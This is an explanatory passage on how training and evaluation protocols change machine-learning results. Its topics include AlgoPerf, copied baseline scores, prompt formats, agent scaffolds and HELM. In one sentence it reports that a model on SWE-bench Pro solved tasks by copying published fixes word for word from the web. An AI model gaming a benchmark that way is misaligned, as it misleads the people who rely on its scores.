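Planning a longer training run can also make a method look slow. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with AdamW for either 186,666 or 233,333 steps, using the same hyperparameters and 20 seeds for each length. The median error was 22.7% for the shorter runs and 22.6% for the longer ones, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. Researchers who want the lowest error tend to allow many steps. Someone who used the longer run from such a paper as a baseline could present AdamW with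 fewer planned steps as a new method and claim that it was 1.25 times as fast.

### Learning curves that cross

Suppose two methods have the following validation errors.

| Hours of training | Error of method A | Error of method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 55% |
| 20 | 30% | 38% |
| 30 | 27% | 29% |
| 40 | 26% | 25% |
| 50 | 25.5% | 23% |

A has the lower error after 30 hours of training, but B is ahead by 40 hours. The comparison depends just as much on the target error. A reaches 30% after 20 hours and B after about 29, so A looks 1.4 times as fast. B reaches 26% slightly sooner, and only B reaches 24%. Averaging the error over the whole run would favour A, although most users care little about a model's error on the first day of training.

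The error curves of two training runs can cross repeatedly. Dahl and colleagues show two ResNet-50 runs that ended at 24.0% and 24.4% error. Even when they plotted only the best error each run had reached so far, the curves crossed several times, and the run that was behind for most of training finished with the lower error.

Wen and colleagues found that rankings of language-model optimizers can flip while the learning rate decays. The formula above suggests one reason. An optimizer that jitters more at a high learning rate looks worse in the middle of training but gains more when the rate falls. A badly chosen weight decay can also make the loss fall faster at first and then level off too early. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only final checkpoints from runs that have completed their planned decay.

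The best optimizer can change with training length, even when a study compares only final checkpoints. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. At one to four times that amount, Muon was the best optimizer in the study. At eight times, Soap and Kron overtook it, and Soap still led Muon at 16 times. Developers often train small models far beyond 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to use, so they could easily choose the wrong optimizer from a comparison of short runs.

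### Early stopping against newer methods

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, provides a well-known case of a stopping rule accounting for apparent progress. Researchers had long trained such networks for as many steps as they could, because extra training rarely hurts ordinary accuracy much. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter found that extra training reduces accuracy under attack, which peaked soon after the first drop in the learning rate and then declined, while performance on the training images kept improving.

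The three researchers then stopped the standard method near its peak, which matched the gains of almost all the newer methods that claimed to improve on it. A paper therefore needs to apply early stopping to its baseline before crediting a gain to anything else, though the result doesn't show that the newer ideas were useless. The stopping rule also has to use accuracy on validation images that are under attack, because a rule based on ordinary accuracy would let training continue past the peak.

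### Two conflicting scaling laws

Training details also explain a disagreement that influenced how developers spent their computing budgets. A scaling law for language models predicts the best model size $N$ for a given amount of computation $C$:

$$N \propto C^a$$

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best model size grows in proportion to computation raised to the power $a = 0.88$. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated $a$ at 0.5. With 100 times as much computation, a lab should train a model 58 times as large on less than twice as much text under the first estimate, or a model ten times as large on ten times as much text under the second. DeepMind used the second estimate to train Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models that had used similar amounts of computation.

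Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the OpenAI team had gone wrong by not matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this by imitating the OpenAI experiments and correcting one thing at a time. The study analysed over 900 training runs of models with 5 to 901 million parameters. The table gives the results on one of two text collections.

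| Setup | Exponent $a$ |
|---|---|
| Close imitation of the OpenAI experiments | 0.835 |
| Also counting the computation in the network's last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.602 |
| Also matching the decay to the length of each run | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with no decay at all | 0.497 |

Warm-up is the opening phase of training, when the learning rate climbs to its peak. In the OpenAI setup, it lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size. For small models, that was about as long as the ideal training run, or longer, so they needed extra text to finish the warm-up. This made small models appear to need more data than they did and exaggerated how fast the best model size grows with compute.

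The decay was indeed badly matched. The OpenAI plan stretched over 131 billion tokens, but none of the best runs at this scale needed more than 10 billion, by which point the rate had fallen by less than 1.5%. Yet correcting this barely changed the exponent, and the final setup reproduced DeepMind's value with a constant learning rate. The suspicion was therefore mostly wrong, at least for models of this size. (How much of the gap each correction closes may depend on the order in which one makes them.)

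Decay still lowered the loss considerably, and its benefit lasted at larger scales. The stopping rule can therefore greatly affect a model's quality while barely changing the best way to divide computation between model size and text. Matching the decay to every budget also roughly doubled the computation needed for the experiment, because each budget needs its own run, whereas one long run at a constant learning rate can supply results for many budgets.

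### How AlgoPerf works

AlgoPerf is a benchmark designed to settle in advance the rules for comparing training algorithms. It comes from MLCommons, which also runs MLPerf, but it holds the hardware fixed and varies the algorithm. Dahl and colleagues describe the original design, which has eight workloads. Each workload combines a dataset, a network, a loss, a target score and a time limit. The tasks are predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing MRI scans, predicting properties of molecules, translating German into English, classifying images and recognising speech. The last two tasks each have two workloads, which use different networks.

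An entry may control the weight updates, the optimizer's initialization, the selection of training examples and the batch size. It may not change the network or add new ways of altering the data. Timing ends when the entry reaches the target on a machine with eight Nvidia V100 chips.

The organisers set the targets with a fixed procedure:

1. They gave four standard optimizers 200 hyperparameter settings each on every workload, with three quarters of the time limit.
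2. They took the setting with the best validation score and retrained the network with 20 new seeds.
3. They used the median of the 20 best validation scores as the target.

The median guards against a lucky run. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the procedure gave a target error of 22.57%.

Entrants choose between two sets of tuning rules. Under external tuning, they supply one range of hyperparameter settings for use on all workloads. The organisers try several settings from it on each workload and count only the fastest. Under self-tuning, the entry gets a single run with a longer time limit, and any tuning it does counts towards its time. In both cases the organisers repeat the process five times and take the median time.

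Small changes to a network can reverse a ranking. In one experiment by Dahl and colleagues, an optimizer called Nesterov had an error of 3.8% on small images, against 4.1% for AdamW. When they changed how far the filters in the network's last block move at each step, Nesterov's error rose to 7.3%, while AdamW's was 4.2%. Adding a warm-up brought Nesterov back to 3.8%. The design therefore also includes held-out variants of the workloads, such as one with a different activation function, which the organisers draw at random after entries close. An entry that fails on a variant loses its credit for the original workload.

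To combine the workloads, AlgoPerf uses performance profiles. Let $r_w$ be an entry's time on workload $w$ divided by the fastest entry's time. The profile $\rho(\tau)$ is the share of workloads on which $r_w$ is at most $\tau$, and the final score is the area under it from 1 to 4, divided by 3. For $n$ workloads this is the same as

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w}\max\left(0,\ \frac{4-r_w}{3}\right)$$

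A missed target counts as an infinite time and adds nothing to the score. An entry that is fastest on four of the eight workloads but misses the other four targets scores 0.5. An entry that hits all eight targets, but takes 1.5 times as long as the fastest entry each time, scores 0.83. The formula therefore rewards reliability more than occasional speed.

Like a win rate, the score also depends on the other entries. In the first competition, one entry was so fast on the molecule workload that several others exceeded the fourfold limit and received no credit for that workload.

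### Results of the competitions

The first competition drew 18 entries from ten teams. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report that scoring them took about 49,000 hours on the eight-chip machine, which is more than five years on a single machine. To save money, the organisers had already cut the number of settings per round of external tuning from 20 to 5.

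A team from Meta won under external tuning with Distributed Shampoo, an optimizer that was about 28% faster on average than the baseline, a tuned relative of AdamW called NadamW. Distributed Shampoo was the fastest on only two of the eight workloads, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest entry. No entry under either set of rules reached every target.

Schedule-Free AdamW won under self-tuning and was the only entry to beat the self-tuning baseline, by about 8% in speed. It averages the weights over time instead of relying on a planned learning-rate decay, so nobody has to fix the length of training beforehand. It was also about 10% faster than the externally tuned baseline on the seven workloads where both succeeded.

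Average speedups can hide failures. CASPR Adaptive ranked third by average speedup under external tuning, although it earned credit on only four of the eight workloads. The calculation treats an entry that misses a target as if it had reached it just after the time limit, which overstates the speedup of entries that would never have reached it.

The ranking was fairly robust to the choice of workloads. Leaving out any single workload changed the winner in only one case, and ignoring the held-out variants only swapped two lower-ranked entries. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues recommend dropping the variants to save money, though they acknowledge that the prospect of being tested on unseen variants may have kept entrants from specialising too much.

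A later round under self-tuning rules had 13 entries, added a ninth workload, in language modelling, and ran on four newer A100 chips. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, report that an improved version of Schedule-Free AdamW came first, reaching six of nine targets. Second place went to an entry submitted as AdEMAMix, which adds a long-term average of past gradients to AdamW. Its settings phased in this average over 500,000 steps, but the workloads last only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the entry was effectively a well-tuned AdamW. A version that phased the average in on time came twelfth. Someone who read only the leaderboard would have credited AdEMAMix with a result that was due to AdamW.

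### How much depends on the target

An entry that narrowly misses a target gets the same result as one that fails completely. In the first competition, only one entry reliably reached the target for ResNet-50. Distributed Shampoo and the baseline each reached it in at least one of the five repetitions and fell just short in the others.

In the later round, Muon rose from sixth place to first when the organisers made every target 12% easier. This is strong evidence that the ranking depends on the target. It is weaker evidence that Muon is best for someone with modest requirements, because the entrants had planned their runs for the original targets, and some would have used a faster decay for easier ones. Easing every target by the same percentage also shortens training more on some workloads than on others. With targets 10% easier, NadamW needed 5% of its original time on the advertising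 workload but 75% on language modelling.

A target can also be too hard. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) points out that time to a target is a useful measure only if a large enough share of the algorithms reach it.

Dahl and colleagues concede that any target is somewhat arbitrary and argue that it should therefore be fixed before the comparison. Doing so is a good safeguard against researchers picking whichever target suits their method, but a user with a different requirement still needs the times for several targets. Entrants also learn from the targets what score is attainable and roughly how long it should take to reach, which people rarely know about a new problem.

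### Time on one machine

AlgoPerf measures running time, so its results depend on the chips and software. In the baseline tests by Dahl and colleagues, SAM, an optimizer that does extra work at each step, scored 0.73 when they counted steps and 0.12 when they counted time. Adafactor, another optimizer, fell from 0.48 to 0.24. Its steps took only 10 to 20% longer than AdamW's on several workloads, but as a result it ran out of time before reaching some targets. The difference was much smaller on Google's own chips.

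Counting steps would be a worse official rule than measuring time, because entrants may define a step as they like and could put unlimited computation into each one. Users also pay for hours, not steps. But a result in hours partly measures how well the algorithm was programmed. The later round included two versions of Muon, which scored 0.42 and 0.28. Most of that gap came from their hyperparameters, but programming mattered too. Dividing Muon's matrix calculations among the chips, instead of having each chip repeat all of them, raised the better version's score from 0.38 to 0.42. If an algorithm needs fewer steps than its rivals but more time, it may therefore be worth improving its software before dismissing it.

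### Choosing a checkpoint on the test data

Reporting the checkpoint with the best test score, as the metric-learning papers discussed earlier did, inflates the result. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 90% and the test has 1,000 questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, the best would score about 91.5% on average. Checkpoints from one run mostly get the same questions wrong, but even with a correlation of 0.8 between their scores, the best would average about 90.7%. That is enough to create a lead over a baseline if the researcher reported only the baseline's final checkpoint.

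Choosing the checkpoint on validation data keeps the test data out of the choice. AlgoPerf's original design required entries to reach both a validation target and a separate test target, but the competition dropped the test target to simplify scoring. Timing stops when the validation score first reaches the target, so an entry whose score fluctuates can finish earlier than a steadier one with the same average. The fluctuating entry's model may then fall slightly short of the target on new data.

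## Comparing scores reported in different papers

A paper on a new method usually lists its score next to those of older methods. The researchers can rerun the older methods or copy the scores from earlier papers. Copying takes almost no work, and nobody can accuse them of running an older method badly. But copied scores come from other laboratories, whose tuning, seeds and stopping rules may differ, and each of these can shift a score.

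Let $s(A,P)$ be the score of method $A$ under protocol $P$. If researchers run their new method $A$ under $P$ and copy the score of baseline $B$ from a paper that used protocol $Q$, the gap in their table is

$$s(A,P)-s(B,Q) = \big[s(A,P)-s(B,P)\big] + \big[s(B,P)-s(B,Q)\big]$$

When the score for a baseline $B$ is copied from another paper, its gap from the score of a new method $A$ combines the difference between the methods with the effect of the protocol on $B$. The protocol effect does not depend on $A$. Suppose $A$ scores 82%, the copied score for $B$ is 79%, and $B$ would have scored 81% under $A$'s protocol. The method then accounts for only one point of the reported three-point lead.

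Rerunning a baseline, instead of copying its published score, removes differences in evaluation setup but brings back the problem of unequal tuning. A table that mixes copied and rerun scores is the hardest to interpret, because the rerun scores share the new method's setup, while each copied score may come from a different one.

### An audit of satellite-image models

Geospatial foundation models are networks pretrained on satellite images so that other people can adapt them to tasks such as mapping crops or floods. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 152 papers on these models and their predecessors, published between 2019 and 2025. The papers used 401 different benchmarks, with an average of only 2.6 evaluations per benchmark. Of the 143 papers in this part of the audit, 50 used none of the ten most common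 benchmarks, so many pairs of models have no shared test.

Corley and colleagues checked whether papers that share a test agree. They used two language models to extract the results, and 11,488 remained after cleaning. They then grouped results with the same model, benchmark, metric, adaptation method and amount of training data. In 252 of these groups, at least two papers reported a score.

| Gap between the highest and lowest reported score | Groups | Share of the 252 |
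|---|---|---|
| At least 5 points | 47 | 18.7% |
| At least 10 points | 18 | 7.1% |
| More than 20 points | 6 | 2.4% |

The median gap was only 0.1 points, so in half of the groups the papers agree almost exactly. This is probably because papers often copy scores from earlier ones, which makes the gap zero without anyone repeating the experiment. Corley and colleagues put the normal variation between seeds at about one point, so independent reruns would seldom agree to within 0.1. The low median therefore may not be strong evidence against the claim in the paper's title.

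Some of the large gaps could also be errors in the grouping. Five people checked the extracted data for 37 of the papers and agreed with 89.3% of it. On the sampled results, however, any two checkers agreed with each other only 68.1% of the time, mostly because they read the protocol differently, not the number. The count of 47 is therefore approximate. If specialists with the paper in front of them can't agree on which protocol it used, an ordinary reader is unlikely to know whether two papers used the same one.

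### One model at 30.1 and 62.2

The audit's most striking case is CROMA, a model tested in four papers on a dataset of cashew plantations. The task is to label every pixel of a satellite image. The metric, mean intersection over union, divides the number of pixels that both the model and the correct map assign to a class by the number that either one assigns to it, then averages the results over the classes. One paper reports 30.1 for CROMA and another reports 62.2.

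Both papers kept CROMA's pretrained weights fixed and trained only a decoder, the part that turns the network's output into a map. Much else could still differ:

- the design of the decoder, which the papers describe only vaguely
- the size of the image pieces and the way the software rescales their brightness
- which wavelengths of light the model received
- the split between training and test images
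- the learning rate and optimizer for the decoder
- whether the average counts every class equally or gives large classes more weight

The decoder is the most likely cause, because the same pattern shows up for other models. SatDiFuser, the paper with the high score for CROMA, used an elaborate decoder called UPerNet and also reported the high scores for two other models on this dataset.

| Model | Lowest reported score | Score in the SatDiFuser paper |
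|---|---|---|
| CROMA | 30.1 | 62.2 |
| DOFA | 27.7 | 53.9 |
| Satlas | 25.1 | 49.1 |

CROMA ranks first and Satlas last in both columns, but comparing CROMA's 30.1 from one column with Satlas's 49.1 from the other would make Satlas look far better. Three models are too few to prove much, and the low scores come from two different papers, but the example suggests that a ranking can stay the same even when a change of protocol doubles every score.

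Papers can also mislabel scores they copy from earlier work. One paper lists a baseline as ResNet-50, but the baseline's scores match those from an earlier experiment with ResNet-18, a smaller network. Readers can't detect this mismatch from the later paper alone.

Even if papers in this field used identical protocols, a new model's lead could come from either its design or its pretraining data when both are new. Of the 126 papers that name their pretraining data, 94 used a combination that no other paper used.

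### Three ways to ask the same question

The audit's largest gap, 45 points, was for GPT-4o, a language model that neither research team had trained. Tuning and stopping rules therefore can't explain the gap, but it could come from how each team worded the prompts and marked the answers.

The HELM benchmark suite tested three formats for multiple-choice questions. In the joint format, the model sees all the answers and picks one. The separate format puts each answer after the question in turn, and the answer to which the model gives the highest probability counts as its choice. The calibrated format also corrects for how probable each answer is on its own, since common phrases would otherwise have an advantage.

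On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short text, Liang and colleagues found that Meta's OPT-175B scored 79.1% with the separate format, 54.8% with the calibrated one and 30.2% with the joint one. Guessing would give 25%. Depending on the format, a paper could therefore present the same model as quite capable or nearly useless, even with the same questions and metric.

All six models in this experiment scored highest on HellaSwag with the separate format, so a tester could choose one format that suited them all. On OpenBookQA, which tests common sense and elementary science, the best format depended on the model.

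| Format | OPT-175B | Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| Calibrated | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| Joint | 30.9% | 69.6% |

The two models are practically level in the first two rows and nearly 39 points apart in the third.

Small changes in the prompt's wording sometimes had similar effects. On a test of answering questions about a passage, one version of the prompt gave Anthropic's model a score of 67.3% but cut the score of another model, BLOOM, from around 60% to 8.5%. The choice of worked examples in the prompt usually mattered much less. For 24 of 28 models, the median difference in score between the best and worst of three sets of examples was below three points.

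### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far lower there on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the harness. Three such programs were in use, with slightly different prompts and quite different rules for reading an answer:

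- The original program looks only at the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest.
- HELM's program takes the most probable next word or symbol of all those the model knows. If that is "Zygote", the answer is wrong, even if the right letter was the most probable of the four.
- EleutherAI's harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the full answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it.

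| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The first two programs agreed to within 2.5 points on all eight models Hugging Face tested. EleutherAI's program gave strong models lower scores than the other two did, gave weak models higher ones, and ranked Falcon-40B above LLaMA-65B. Copying Meta's published figure into a table of leaderboard results would have inflated LLaMA-65B's score by 15 points.

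Current models are better than these older ones at answering in the required form, so differences this large are probably rarer now on simple tests, but they still occurred after 2023. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) notes that Google reported 71.8% for a Gemini model while outside researchers got 65.22%, both with five worked examples in the prompt. It also criticizes developers for often publishing too little about their prompts for anyone to repeat the test.

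### The scaffold around an agent

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the program that connects the model to its tools. Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they complete by typing commands on a computer. Snorkel AI's page on version 2.1 lists several models under both a neutral scaffold, Terminus 2, and a product from the model's own developer.

| Model | Terminus 2 | Developer's own scaffold |
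|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.9% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.6% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 68.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.7 by nearly eight points with the neutral scaffold and trails it by three when each model uses its developer's product. Each score has a margin of error of about three points either way, so only Gemini 3 Pro's lead is likely to be real. That lead also goes against the assumption that a company's own scaffold suits its model best.

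A model's score can depend on the scaffold used to run it. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. A buyer who found the two figures in different places could easily take them for the scores of two different models. On another software benchmark, changing only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

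Small experiments need more caution. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed one setting in the software of τ-bench, the customer-service test, and GPT-4o's score fell from 66.7% to 40.0%. The experiment had only 15 tasks, so this was a drop of four tasks. Rerunning another model with nothing changed moved its score by two tasks.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for models with downloadable weights, the scaffold hardly affected the share of tasks solved and had more effect on cost. But most of the systems listed solve over 90% of the tasks, which leaves little room for any scaffold to help.

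### Why more tasks don't settle it

If scaffolds added the same number of points to every model, they would distort tables that mix scaffolds but leave the order within each scaffold alone. The harder problem is that some scaffolds suit some models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured this with a method from educational testing that separates the sources of variation in a score. For a benchmark with $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

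$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ is the variance from tasks that suit particular models, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance from scaffolds that suit particular models, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 means that the scores contain no irrelevant variation.

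Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator but not the third. If $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is as large as $\sigma_M^2$ and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed $1/(1+1/2)$, or 0.67, however many tasks it has. Using five scaffolds would raise that limit to 0.83.

Across nine agent benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, while the reliability of rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, ranged from 0.94 to 0.99. A leaderboard can therefore help buyers choose a product without reliably showing which company has the best model. Adding tasks doesn't always fix this. Online-Mind2Web, which tests how well agents use websites, already has 300 tasks, and adding infinitely many more would raise the reliability of its model rankings only from 0.148 to 0.153.

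Most of these benchmarks had results for only two scaffolds, and the rest had three, so the estimates are rough. On Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between the rankings from two scaffolds was 0.15, with a 95% interval of almost zero to 0.58.

### Machines, networks and versions

Even the same model and scaffold can get different scores on different computers, because an agent runs programs as part of its work. If a program briefly needs more memory than the tester allows, the computer stops it and the agent may fail the task. gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic varied only the machine's resources. Scores differed by up to six points across six settings. According to ZenML, Anthropic began this work because its own scores did not match the official leaderboard.

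According to samsen-knowledge's *Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability*, Anthropic advises doubting any lead below three points unless the testers have published their machine settings. Terminal-Bench's makers have since addressed the effect of these settings in version 4.0 by first running the tasks with plenty of spare time and memory, then choosing limits that don't affect the results.

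Internet access can affect scores even more. SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from real software projects whose repairs are public. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied the published repair word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked the website that hosts the repairs, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are about 16% of the benchmark, so two honest testers with different network settings could have published very different scores for this model.

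A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and corrected them in version 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points, although the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958). Scores from version 2.0 are therefore still useful for comparing agents tested on that version, but they can't be compared directly with scores from version 2.1.

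### When the protocol changes the winner

Most of the evidence so far concerns the size of scores. A reader who only wants to know which model to use could ignore it if the same model always came out best. Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, tested whether it does, using forecasts of PM10, a type of particulate air pollution.

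Monahan and da Silva used daily measurements from 425 European stations and 365 American ones to compare three forecasting methods: a simple rule that predicts no change in pollution, a classical statistical model, and a machine-learning method called XGBoost. They applied two common protocols. A static split trains each model once on the older part of the record, while rolling evaluation retrains it every month on all the data up to that point. Both protocols used forecasts for the same days, made one to seven days ahead. Monahan and da Silva counted a change of winner if a different method did best on at least four of the seven forecast lengths.

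They also measured how often the winner changed when the protocol stayed the same and only a minor setting differed.

| What changed | Winner changed, Europe | Winner changed, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Static split to rolling evaluation | 35.3% of stations | 31.5% of stations |
| End of the training data, by one or three months | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Monthly retraining date, by 15 days | 4.9% | 6.3% |
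| Static split to rolling evaluation, with nine methods | 60.2% | 67.4% |

The choice of protocol changed which method won at about a third of the stations, far more often than the minor settings did. With nine methods, it changed the winner at well over half of the stations, probably because more methods scored close to the best one. The minor settings also changed the winner more often with nine methods. Moving the retraining date by 15 days did so at 22.8% of the European stations.

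The static models' older training data can't be the main cause of the disagreement between the two rankings. At the typical European station, that data stopped 637 days before the test began, but closing the gap barely reduced the disagreement.

Many of these changes would do a user little harm, because the methods were often so close that choosing the wrong one would lose little accuracy. Under rolling evaluation, a statistical test could not rule out any of the three methods as the best in 65.3% of the combinations of station and forecast length. The changes matter more for a paper that names a best method, because that result may depend on a choice the paper mentions only briefly. The evidence covers only one pollutant and one kind of forecast.

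At first, the study mistakenly changed the days on which the models made their forecasts when it moved the retraining date. Disagreement between the rankings (1 minus Kendall's correlation) was 0.72, nearly as large as the 0.80 from switching protocols. It fell to 0.23 when both runs used the same days. Papers that each draw their own test set from the same collection can therefore disagree about the best model just because their test sets differ, which matters when one paper copies scores from another.

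### One name for several metrics

Copying a score is even riskier when the two papers use the same name for different metrics. Corley and colleagues excluded three benchmarks from their audit because papers used the abbreviation mAP for several ways of scoring object detection.

The problem is common in tests of AI safety. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and records their metric definitions.

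| Name | What it can refer to |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Sorting harmful from harmless text, answering factual questions, or obeying a set of rules |
| F1 (a balance of missed cases and false alarms) | Detecting different things, in units that range from single claims to whole texts |
| Safety score | Never revealing forbidden information, an equally weighted average, or a weighted score for medical safety |
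| Refusal rate | Refusing harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, or declining to answer when unsure |
| Attack success rate | The share of attacks that work, the variety of attacks that work, or the severity of the result |

A refusal rate of 90% is good if the requests were harmful and bad if they were harmless. An attack success rate depends on whether the tester counts prompts or strategies. If a tester tries 200 prompts based on ten strategies, and 30 prompts from six of the strategies succeed, the success rate is 15% by prompt and 60% by strategy.

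The entries for accuracy and F1 are less troubling because those metrics keep their formulas and only the task changes, as it does between any two benchmarks. Few readers would compare a score for factual answers with one for obeying rules. "Safety score" is more likely to mislead because the name suggests a common scale that doesn't exist. Solanke's catalogue shows that these clashes exist across well-known benchmarks, but not how often they occur or how many published comparisons they have spoiled.

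### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to mark every row of a results table as copied or rerun. Corley and colleagues want each copied row to include its source and the protocol used there, and each rerun row to include its settings. If a rerun score is far from the published one, the paper should point this out instead of quietly replacing the old figure. Marking rows doesn't correct any scores, but it helps readers see which gaps to distrust, and it would have made the true amount of agreement in the audit easy to measure.

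Rerunning a model requires its weights, but 59 of the 152 papers in the audit (39%) released none. Of these, 29 published their code, so checking their results would mean training the model again. Releasing weights takes little work, but some developers can't do it because of licences on the satellite images or security rules, and others would lose a commercial advantage. Corley and colleagues ask these developers to state why they are withholding the weights.

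A shared harness, which every laboratory uses to test its models, standardizes many details of the protocol. But someone has to maintain it, and any flaw affects everyone's results. The EleutherAI software that produced the odd MMLU scores was a shared harness. Its results were comparable with one another but not with published ones. After its developers changed it to match the original program, Hugging Face had to rerun all the models on the leaderboard. A fixed set of tests also encourages researchers to tune their models to it, as Corley and colleagues admit.

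Keeping the tasks sound also takes skilled labour. Dan and colleagues paid 23 engineers for a total of 404 hours to examine 200 suspect tasks, about two hours per task.

The strongest objection to standardisation is that treating models identically can be unfair. Liang and colleagues wanted to hold the prompt format constant because they were comparing models, not prompts. But in their results on OpenBookQA, the best format for Anthropic's model was the worst for the other five. If every model uses the joint format, Anthropic's model beats OPT by 39 points. If every model uses the calibrated format, it loses by 3 points, and if each model uses its own best format, it wins by 11.

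The last comparison is probably the most useful to a company that will write its own prompts, because the company would use whichever format worked best. It is also the easiest to abuse, because a developer can try fifty prompts on its own model and two on a rival's, which is the same problem as the unequal tuning budgets described earlier. Picking the best prompt by its score on the test set also inflates the result. To make the comparison fair, testers would need to try the same number of prompts on every model and choose among them using separate questions. For someone who types questions without preparation, one plain prompt for all models is the better test. Publishing both scores would serve both readers but roughly double the cost of testing.

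Scaffolds raise the same issue. Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for combinations of model and scaffold, which is accurate but doesn't show which model is better. Hardy and colleagues recommend testing each model with several scaffolds if the claim is about models. That multiplies the cost, but testers could save money by running fewer tasks. The nine benchmarks in the study's main analysis cost more than $47,000 to run in full, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks from each would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. Spending the savings on more scaffolds would improve a ranking of models more than running the remaining tasks would.

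## What comprehensive evaluation suites fix

A comprehensive suite runs many benchmarks under shared rules, so it can fix several of these problems at once. Some suites measure qualities that a single score leaves out, such as robustness, fairness and cost. The best-known of these is HELM, which Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released in November 2022. Other suites control how researchers tune and select the models they compare.

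### HELM's grid

Liang and colleagues first listed what one might want to test, then chose which of those things to include. They call each test situation a scenario and describe it by its task, its domain (what the text is about, who wrote it and when) and its language. Answering English questions about film scripts is one scenario. Writing the list first makes it easier to see what is missing, such as languages other than English in the first version. This partly answers the complaint that makers of general benchmarks choose their tasks by convenience, though the final choice still depended partly on what was feasible.

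HELM aims to measure seven qualities in each of its 16 core scenarios: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Liang and colleagues measured 98 of the 112 combinations. Eight of the 14 missing combinations are for bias and toxicity on four multiple-choice tests, where the model picks an answer and writes no text that could be biased or toxic. The other six are for calibration, robustness and fairness on two news-summary datasets. Altering an article to test a summariser's robustness or fairness is doubtful, because it is unclear exactly how the correct summary should change.

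Another 26 scenarios examine particular skills and risks, such as legal reasoning or the reciting of copyrighted text.

Earlier suites mostly tested qualities like toxicity on separate, specially written prompts. Those prompts can show whether a model will produce abuse when provoked, but not how often it does so while summarising the news. With a grid of uses and qualities, a reader can pick one use and see all the qualities measured for it.

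### Three qualities on the same questions

To measure robustness, HELM makes several altered copies of each question, with common misspellings or changed capital letters, and counts only the worst result:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{t}\ s\big(f(t(x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $t$ runs over the alterations, $f$ is the model and $s$ is the score for a single answer. The result depends on the number of alterations. If a model answers each altered copy correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it scores 95% with one copy per question and 81% with four. HELM's robustness scores are therefore comparable with one another, but not with scores from a suite that uses different alterations.

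A robust model should also change its answer when an edit to the text changes the correct one. HELM tests this in two scenarios with edited texts, such as a film review rewritten from praise to complaint. Few datasets include such edits, because people have to write them.

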